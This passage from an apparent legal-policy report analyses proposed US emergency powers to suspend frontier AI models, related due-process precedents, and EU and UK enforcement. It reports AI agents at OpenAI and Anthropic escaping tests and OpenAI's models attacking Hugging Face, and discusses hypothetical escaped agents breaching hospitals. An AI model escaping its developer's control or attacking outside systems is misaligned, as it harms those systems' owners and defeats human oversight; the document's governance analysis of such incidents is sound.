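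Anthropic had no formal hearing before or after the order. The Constitution allows officials to act before holding a hearing in a real emergency, so the lack of one on Friday afternoon is defensible. A fair process would then have given Anthropic the unclassified evidence and a prompt chance to rebut it, as the court required for the wind-farm owner in *Ralls*. The daily talks partly served this purpose, but nobody outside them could check what officials had relied on, and customers like Legion had no say.

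The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that to be consistent, the government should also have restricted other models with similar hacking abilities. Rozenshtein reported in mid-June that the government had no plans to do so. Officials did ask OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, but they made that request before the launch. Anthropic received an order after its launch, with a threat of prosecution.

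Other agencies had a visible role only in the repair work. Anthropic says it dealt with the Treasury, two White House offices and several national-security agencies over the ten weeks to June 30, but Lutnick alone signed the order. Before signing, he could have asked CAISI to try Amazon's prompts on other models. That could have been quick, since Anthropic said the same evening that it had already confirmed that other models had the same level of ability. CISA could also have warned him which defenders would lose a tool they were using.

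A cross-agency body could include both checks in its emergency procedure without giving any agency a veto. But a secretary who disliked the procedure could still send an "is informed" letter unless Congress prevented it, as the FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risks.

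## Emergency suspension orders written into statute

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency. It would require deadlines and a hearing, which the June order against Anthropic lacked. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security, and the SAFE AI Act would give one to Commerce.

### What the Secretary must find

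The Secretary could act against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The harm must be on the catastrophic scale used in the bill's auditing rules, such as more than 50 deaths, and must come about in one of three ways:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and the help is not publicly available.
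- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition requires only the risk, not the disaster itself, to be present or impending. A model that could help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents a catastrophic risk today. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend almost any model with a serious dangerous ability, even without an emergency. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a judge would probably agree. Congress could settle the question by requiring that the harm be likely to occur before ordinary enforcement could prevent it.

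The power in section 8 would cover every frontier developer, including a start-up with no revenue that had trained a model above the computing threshold. This is sensible, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for focusing on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", but that describes the auditing rules better than section 8.

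A referral from an independent verification organization could prompt an order, but the Secretary could also issue one without a referral. ARI argues that this power is essential because the government must always be able to act when private assessors fail.

The Secretary's order could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or allow use only with specified safeguards, without shutting a model down completely. For example, it could bar anonymous customers from using a model for hacking tasks while letting hospitals keep using it to repair their networks.

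### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary could skip the notice but would have to explain why in writing and serve the explanation with the order. The developer would then promptly get its chance to fix the problem.

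Every order would have to identify the model, describe the danger, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the restriction. It would also have to describe any repair that could remove the danger. Anthropic had to work out much of this in talks with officials.

A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. The Secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional order was still in effect, and only after deciding any request for a hearing or after the deadline to request a hearing had passed.

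A developer would have ten days from service of a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The order would lapse 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. The table shows how an early request shortens the process.

| Event | Hearing requested on day 10 | Hearing requested on day 1 |
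|---|---|---|
| Secretary serves the provisional order | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Decision due | Day 40 | Day 31 |
| Provisional order lapses if there is no final order | Day 45 | Day 38 |
| Final order lapses, if issued on the day the decision is due | Day 130 | Day 121 |

If the developer makes its request as late as possible, the Secretary has only five days between the decision deadline and the lapse of the provisional order. The seven-day rule would allow until day 47, but the 45-day limit comes first. A request made before day 8 always makes the last possible lapse earlier, and a quick decision makes it earlier still. If the developer asked on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 10, the provisional order would lapse on day 17 unless a final order replaced it.

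If the Secretary missed the hearing deadline, the provisional order would still lapse on day 45, and the Secretary could not issue a final order until there was a decision, so a long enough delay would free the developer. The Secretary also could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

A final order lasts 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it indefinitely by making a new finding each time. Three renewals of the order in the table's middle column would extend it to day 400. That could be longer than the model's commercial life, so the quality of the later findings matters as much as the speed of the first.

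The developer could also ask the Secretary to rescind an order at any time, and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift the order, or the relevant part of it, once the developer met the stated conditions or the imminent risk had passed. Such a request could be faster than the hearing, but the bill puts the burden of proof on the Secretary only at the hearing.

### Modified and derived models

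Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any model made by changing the suspended model's weights, for example through further training or by merging it with another model. Without this rule, a developer could make a trivial change, rename the model and release it again.

Under the rule, a model retrained to refuse dangerous requests would also remain suspended until the Secretary lifted the order or the order's terms allowed its release. The Secretary could avoid this delay by writing the original order to exempt any version with that safeguard.

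An order would also cover a later model if the developer trained it "in substantial part" on the suspended model's answers, weights or internal workings. Developers often use one model to produce training material for the next, so suspending one model could delay a company's whole line of products. The bill does not say how much training material is substantial, so the developer and the Secretary could reasonably disagree about whether an order covers a new model that got a tenth of its training examples from the suspended one.

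An order also covers fewer derived models than it appears to, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know about the order and act together with them. It would probably not bind a competitor that independently copied the model's abilities by collecting its answers.

### The hearing and the evidence

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules on suspending contractors define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that meaning, the Secretary could win without showing that a catastrophe was more likely than not. A low standard is defensible for a short suspension but harder to justify after several renewals.

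The developer would get all the information the Secretary relied on, a stronger right than the wind-farm owner won in *Ralls*. Section 8 has no exception for classified evidence. The government would probably argue that other laws still protect it, so Congress should decide whether the developer gets an unclassified summary or whether a lawyer with a security clearance may see the original.

The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, who might be a member of the Secretary's own staff. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before a full finding, but only if the department had published relevant testing methods. This condition gives a cautious department a reason not to publish any methods. A better rule would require the department to publish methods by a fixed date and to explain any emergency finding that did not use them.

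The Secretary would have to send each order to the Senate and House commerce and judiciary committees within three days, and report twice a year on how the department had used the power. The orders would not have to go to the committees on intelligence, homeland security and the armed services, although their members are more likely to know how a suspension would affect spying or military operations. The department would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

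### When a judge can intervene

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days of the filing. Filing would not suspend the order. The judge would ask whether the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and either side could appeal within 30 days of the judgment.

Courts can normally pause an order before they reach a final decision, but section 8 lets the judge suspend or stay a final order "only if" the judge determines that the order is unlawful. A developer could therefore have to wait for nearly a full decision before getting temporary relief, and the 90 days might be over by then.

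Provisional orders are a bigger problem because the bill bars courts from reviewing one until the Secretary has issued a final order. Suppose the Secretary suspends a model on its launch day, issues no final order and lets the suspension lapse after 45 days. Without a final order, the developer could not sue during the suspension or afterward. Competitors would have gained six weeks, and no judge would have assessed the evidence. In its summary of section 8, Rep. Lori Trahan's office promises "exclusive judicial review" but does not mention this gap.

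There is an exception for claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could use it to challenge the procedure itself. The exception less clearly covers a claim that the Secretary punished one company for criticizing the president. A judge would probably hear that claim anyway, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required Congress to be very clear before it bars courts from hearing constitutional claims. But a developer whose only complaint was that the Secretary had misread a test would have no obvious way to sue.

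The gap would matter even more if the developer had disobeyed. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prosecute meat sellers for breaking wartime price rules without letting them contest the rules at trial. The sellers could have challenged the rules earlier in a special court. A developer prosecuted for defying a provisional order that had since lapsed would have had no such chance, so a judge might refuse to convict without first examining the order.

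The sponsors have a good reason to keep judges out at first, since a judge who knows little about AI could lift an order before anyone has explained the danger. But that reason is much weaker by day 45. Congress could let developers challenge a provisional order after 14 days, and let the case continue even if the order lapses.

### Fines and prison

The penalty for violating an emergency order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. Defying one for 45 days could therefore cost $450 million, or more if a court found several violations on the same day. The Kill Switch bill would set a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying its emergency provisions, or $900 million over 45 days.

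A company that barely qualified as a very large frontier developer, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, would take more than two days to bring in $10 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take less than two hours. For a company that large, the criminal penalty would be a stronger deterrent. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or willfully directed others to do so, could face up to ten years in prison.

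The FRONTIER Act would require the Attorney General to sue to collect the fine, while the Kill Switch bill would let Homeland Security impose a fine itself after a hearing. A company could argue that this second process denies it a jury trial, citing *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Supreme Court held in that case that the government must seek penalties for securities fraud in a court where the defendant can have a jury. The government could reply that defying a shutdown order is a new kind of offense, unlike fraud, which courts have dealt with for centuries.

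### What the exclusivity clause leaves open

The clause that makes section 8 the only route for emergency restrictions would bind even the president. A developer could sue to stop an official who used another route, and no other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. Congress would need to add that reference to the Kill Switch bill to pass it as well.

The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the official's reason for acting. The June 2026 letter was based on export law and the danger of foreign military use. After the FRONTIER Act passed, an official could send the same letter and say that the concern was espionage, or a danger too small to count as catastrophic. The developer could try to prove that catastrophic risk was the real reason, but that would be hard if the letter was short and the evidence classified.

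As a result, an official who feared an immediate catastrophe would have to follow section 8, with its hearing and deadlines, while one who feared something less serious could use export law and avoid both. Congress could fix this by making the clause cover any order that suspends a frontier model's general use because of its abilities, whatever reason the official gives. The clause would then need exceptions for ordinary export cases, such as the sale of a model to a sanctioned army.

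### The Kill Switch bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because Homeland Security must first determine that a covered incident has occurred.

One such incident, a "loss-of-control scenario", occurs whenever a covered system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition is so broad that it could allow orders over minor mistakes. For example, an AI agent that deleted a customer's files while trying to save disk space might qualify, though the order would have to be proportionate.

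It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the accident at OpenAI that helped draw attention to it. Roll Call noted that Lieu introduced the bill days after news of the accident, but the House version has a drafting date of July 13, before Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI could argue that its models attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, which the bill excludes. Homeland Security would reply that the test stopped being structured once the models got out. The bill also covers only companies that make the technology in question available to others, and one of the models was unreleased. Section 8 avoids both problems by covering internal use.

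The Kill Switch bill's best idea is to require companies to be able to obey an order before they receive one. Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to issue a rule requiring companies to be able to shut down their models and suspend particular accounts. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable requirement, so a company might receive an order without ever having practiced switching its model off.

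The bill would also require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators would need. The company would have to warn users where practicable, since some, such as hospitals, would need the warning. It would also have to confirm that it had complied, and Homeland Security would then check.

An exception for technical defects could undo much of this, because a defect that leads to a violation does not count as one if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a software bug made a shutdown system fail, the company could take 30 days to fix it and owe nothing, although the fines for that period could otherwise reach $600 million. Congress could limit the exception to defects found in routine tests.

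The two bills protect companies in different ways:

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has occurred |
| Review inside the department | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days | Reconsideration, with a decision within five days |
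| If the Secretary does not answer | The provisional order lapses by day 45 | The request counts as refused |
| Ordinary court review | Only after a final order | At once, in the federal appeals court |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | None |

A company would reach a judge sooner under the Kill Switch bill than under the FRONTIER Act, but an order the company did not challenge could remain in force indefinitely. The best combination of the two would take its evidence rules and expiry dates from the FRONTIER Act, and its technical requirements and early access to a court from the Kill Switch bill.

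### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have turned their November outline of the SAFE AI Act into a discussion draft. Jacobs's office described the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It promised both due process and civil penalties. The word "immediate" describes the danger more clearly than the FRONTIER Act's definition does, though "serious" could cover harms far smaller than 50 deaths.

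According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would get the power to halt models almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures, including government safety standards and government evaluators inside AI companies, would take effect only after 18 months. For more than a year, the Secretary might have to decide whether to halt a model without yet having the standards or staff the bill would provide.

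Giving the Secretary the power early is still reasonable, because an emergency could happen before the standards are ready. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act also has no delayed start date, so it could apply before Commerce had licensed any assessors. In both cases, early orders would probably depend on CAISI's existing testers. Congress could require the Secretary to get their written view within a day or two of issuing an order.

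Hashim and colleagues also point out that the SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. The emergency power would then matter mainly for models already in use, or for dangers that appear while a company is still developing or testing a model.

### When government may act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment usually entitles a company to be heard before the government takes its property or stops it from using it. Courts decide how much procedure is necessary with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports, and he argued that they should have given him a full hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him because he could respond in writing beforehand and get a full hearing later. It weighed three things:

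- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

A frontier developer could lose a lot of money in six weeks, and mistakes are fairly likely because tests of dangerous abilities are new. But if the model could kill hundreds of people that night, the government's interest would outweigh both concerns. Its case for skipping notice would be much weaker if the danger had been known for a month.

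*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is the closest precedent. A federal law required inspectors to close a surface mine at once if it put the public in imminent danger, and mine owners objected that they got no hearing first. The Supreme Court upheld the law, noting that it gave inspectors fairly specific standards and let owners request temporary relief, which officials had to grant or deny within five days. Owners who were denied relief could go to court.

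The FRONTIER Act is slower on both counts, since its hearing decision can take until day 40 and ordinary court review comes even later. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court reviewed New York's 15-day suspension of Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, after a drug test on one of his horses. The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but ruled for Barchi because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. A developer could make a similar argument about losing its first six weeks of sales.

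The government's best answer to a due process challenge is *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court allowed regulators up to 90 days to decide whether to continue a bank president's suspension. A grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found good reason to suspect him. An assessor's referral or a CAISI test could play a similar role for a frontier model, though neither is as formal as an indictment. A provisional order would be most vulnerable if the Secretary issued it without any technical assessment, as Section 8 allows.

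Section 8 would probably survive a court challenge in a real emergency, especially if the Secretary had independent evidence. The Kill Switch bill has the same five-day limit as the mining law, but the Secretary could let the five days pass without giving reasons. The bill also does not entitle the company to see the evidence, though courts would probably require disclosure of at least the unclassified part, as in *Ralls*.

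### What an order cannot reach

An emergency order works best on a hosted model, because the developer can switch the model off. Once the developer has published the weights, people who independently download a copy are probably not acting together with the developer, so section 8 would not bind them.

Section 8 covers making a model available for copying, so the Secretary could order a developer not to publish weights. Such an order would have to come before the release, when there is usually less evidence of harm, and it would face the strongest First Amendment objections.

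Foreign models are even harder to suspend. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office reports that officials and AI leaders are debating whether to restrict Chinese models with published weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A Chinese company that does business with Americans might count as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, but it could ignore an order if it had no staff or property in the United States. The Secretary could probably bind an American cloud company working with Moonshot, but not one that had only downloaded the weights.

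An order also does nothing about stolen weights, or about instructions a model has already given an attacker. If a model has escaped and is running on someone else's machines, shutting down the developer's computers will not stop it. The government would then need to warn the owners of those machines and help them remove it, which is a job for CISA and the FBI rather than Commerce.

Finally, the FRONTIER Act excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity. If an intelligence agency lawfully used a frontier model to attack foreign computers, the Secretary of Commerce could not use section 8 to stop the operation, even if the attack might spread out of control. Only the president could settle a dispute between the Secretary and the agency.

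## How the European Union and the United Kingdom arrange these powers

The European Union already has most of the powers that Congress is debating. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand documents from frontier developers, test their models, order a model off the European market and fine companies that refuse. The United Kingdom relies on a government institute that tests models with the developers' consent, and on regulators that each act within their own field.

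### Who decides in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses this risk. Companies that provide these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

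Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the enforcement system "hybrid" because the Commission shares the work with the member states. For the models themselves, however, the Commission decides alone. *Article 88*, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces online, gives it exclusive power and tells it to entrust the work to its AI Office. Three other groups take part:

- The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model and must inform it of other measures, but the Board has no veto.
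- The scientific panel has 60 independent experts who serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission. It advises the AI Office and can warn it about a dangerous model.
- National authorities enforce the Act against most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. They can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but Article 88 does not oblige it to agree.

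For some rules, such as the ban on manipulative systems, the responsible authority depends on who made the product. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a European Commission announcement, explains that the AI Office supervises a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises it.

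The EU therefore has a lead agency with a duty to consult, much like the FRONTIER Act's design but with more advisers. Disagreement among the 27 member states cannot block an evaluation. The arrangement is weak on intelligence, because the EU's AI Act leaves national security to the member states and gives their intelligence agencies no formal part in these decisions. The EU's cybersecurity agency partly makes up for this. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos.

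The AI Office is small for this job. In July 2026 it had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

### A case from alert to fine

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the stages of a case:

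1. The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under *Article 90* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A majority of the members must agree, as Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) specifies, so a full panel needs 31 votes. The Commission can also start a case without an alert.
2. The Commission requests documents and information under *Article 91*. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn the company about fines for false or incomplete answers.
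3. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It can use outside experts and request access to the source code.
4. The Commission can request measures under *Article 93*. It can tell the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
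5. The Commission can fine the company under *Article 101* for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, or for refusing a request at any earlier stage.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide sales in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with sales below €500 million. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, as much as the FRONTIER Act's emergency fine would reach in 150 days. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

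The Commission's access to models could be deeper than anything in the American bills. In July 2026 it adopted procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that let it request a model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, which is valuable because a developer that could watch a test might prepare for the next one.

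The Commission's powers over people and buildings are weaker. Officials can question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), but neither Article 91 nor Article 92 provides for testimony under oath or lets inspectors enter an office. An investigator would learn more from an American subpoena about why OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm.

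Finding independent experts may also be difficult. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts that person has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. The scientific panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which now has evaluators inside OpenAI. People who have worked inside a developer in this way are the most useful evaluators, but their contracts for that work may disqualify them.

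Like CFIUS, the Commission can settle a case by negotiation. If a developer offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often avoid a finding that they broke the law by promising to change their conduct. Anthropic's June commitments to the Commerce Department would have been easier to enforce in this form, since the Commission can fine a company for the underlying breach and reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments.

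### Hearings and urgent orders

*Article 94*, also on activeMind.legal's site, gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety. Under that law, officials must explain a measure and, before imposing it, normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency they can act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible.

Before the Commission can fine a developer, the July rules require it to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file if they promise not to share it with their client. Congress could use the same arrangement for secret evidence in its own emergency procedure, an issue the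 FRONTIER Act leaves open.

The July rules also let the Commission act before it opens a formal case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act.

This power has two weaknesses. First, it requires a likely breach, so a developer that followed every rule but still produced a dangerous model could object to the order. The FRONTIER Act's emergency clause, by contrast, requires only the danger. Second, Article 93 does not mention interim measures, and the Commission created them in rules that were supposed to cover evaluations and the procedure for fines. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted. The Commission would answer that a power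 to withdraw a model is of little use if it always comes too late. That is sensible policy, but a court might still want clearer wording in the AI Act.

The July rules also set no expiry date for interim orders, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last at most 45 days. But the EU gives developers a faster route to a judge, because a company can immediately challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's General Court and ask the court to suspend it while the case is pending.

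### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's page of official answers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Meta has not signed, so it can expect more questions than the companies that did.

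The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests and said the Commission had not written to every provider, but did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*).

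The most important inquiry concerns the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer. Both companies told EU officials about the incidents and handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among other things, officials asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

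On October 9, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the experts told Virkkunen that the leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. Neither the Commission nor the press has reported a qualified alert from the panel.

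On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organizations.

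A fine can come long after a case opens. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. Fines on American companies also have political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

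### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The AI Act was written mainly for models that companies sell. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap because the models that escaped were still being tested internally.

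Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a legal dispute over whether the AI Act applies when a model escapes from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

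The comparison is a good reason to write a law that covers escapes, but it does not show that the AI Act already covers them. The definition depends on what the company was using the model for and whether it had released the model, not on where the damage occurs.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in Europe. The Commission could therefore treat an escape as evidence that a company had poorly managed the risks of the models it sells, without claiming that the Act covers every experimental model. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report fits this argument, since the sources described a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would be strongest if one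 of the models in the test was already on sale.

Timing is another problem, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the Commission's power to fine began on August 2. The duties had already applied for a year, so the Commission could still demand better containment. But OpenAI could reasonably object to a fine for conduct that ended before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a company over weak controls that continued into August, or over misleading answers to the recent requests.

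### British testing by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and tries to defeat their safeguards. It is not a regulator, and no statute lets it demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a developer.

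Developers cooperate partly because the institute is good at the work. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, well over twice as many people as the EU's AI safety team had a year later. Before OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the institute found several jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of dangerous request, and OpenAI fixed them before launch. Developers also get free expert testing, which they can cite when customers or politicians ask about safety.

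Because access depends on consent, the developer also chooses when to give it. Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after releasing the model to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memorandums of understanding with the British government that year, but these are not legally binding. If the institute finds a serious danger and the developer disagrees, it can warn ministers or publish its findings, but it risks losing access to the next model.

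The institute gives Britain influence abroad through an international network of government testers, which also includes its American, Japanese and South Korean counterparts and the EU. Christoph notes that the members are developing shared evaluation methods. The AI Office could use a British test method in an evaluation that a developer has no right to refuse.

### Four regulators in one forum

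Four British regulators with enforcement powers coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The competition, data protection and communications regulators set it up in July 2020, and the financial conduct regulator joined in 2021. The forum has a small staff and shares research, but cannot issue orders. Each regulator keeps its own powers and makes its own decisions.

The forum is most useful to companies that need answers from several regulators. In a pilot that began in April 2024, a company could send one question about a new AI product and get a joint informal answer. Answering jointly takes few resources and can prevent contradictory advice. In 2021, a House of Lords committee had wanted more, including legal duties on the regulators to cooperate, but the government kept the arrangement voluntary.

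The forum can help regulators share information, but it cannot give them powers that Parliament has not granted. This limit mattered in early 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In January, the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X, where many of the images appeared, and the data protection regulator opened its own investigation in February. However, Ofcom could not investigate image-making in Grok's separate app, because the Online Safety Act covered only some chatbots.

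The gap would be larger if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into a British hospital's computer systems. The data protection regulator could investigate the loss of patient records, and the National Cyber Security Centre could help the hospital repair its network. The other three regulators in the forum would probably have no case to pursue. The police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act, but the offence requires that a person knowingly caused unauthorized access, which would be hard to prove if the developer's staff had not known what the agent was doing.

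### British proposals for legislation

The Labour government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Its proposals since then have been narrower. In February 2026, after the Grok scandal, it announced plans to make all AI chatbots follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. That would close the gap Ofcom had found, but would not require a developer to contain a model during testing.

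The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025 and Parliament debated in 2026, comes closer to creating an emergency power. As introduced, it would bring large data centers under security rules and let ministers direct regulated companies to act when national security is at risk. Ministers might be able to use such a direction on a British data center running a dangerous model, but they could do little about a model on servers overseas, such as in Virginia.

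A bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed something closer to a cross-agency body. It would have created an AI Authority to check that existing regulators took account of AI, look for gaps between them and coordinate their work. Bills from individual members of the House of Lords rarely become law without government support.

### What each system can learn and stop

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | UK regulators in the forum |
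|---|---|---|---|
| What it can learn | Company documents, and model access up to an employee's level | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Evidence that each regulator's own law lets it demand |
| What it can stop | A model's availability in the EU | Nothing | Breaches of rules in its own field |
| How fast | Weeks for documents; urgent orders possible but untested | Before release, if the developer gives early access | Often months or years for a full investigation |
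| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million | None | 10 percent of worldwide sales for some breaches |

The British institute can learn about a new model fastest, because a willing developer can give it access within days without a legal request. It is also the easiest body for a developer to shut out. The Commission can require an answer, but it was still reading the replies four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed its accident.

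If testers found on a Friday that a newly released model could help an amateur attack power grids, the British institute could ask the developer to act but could not compel it. The Commission could order the model off the European market that weekend if it could point to a likely breach of the AI Act and complete its own procedures in time. The Commerce Department's June letter shut down two models the same evening, with less legal support and no published reasons.

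The Commission's order would also reach less far than an American one, because it could keep a company from offering a model to Europeans but not from selling it elsewhere. Some developers might withdraw the model everywhere to avoid a second dispute, while others might leave the European market for a few months. Neither the EU nor the UK could physically stop a dangerous test inside an American company's data center.

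## Constitutional limits on appointments, removal and delegated power

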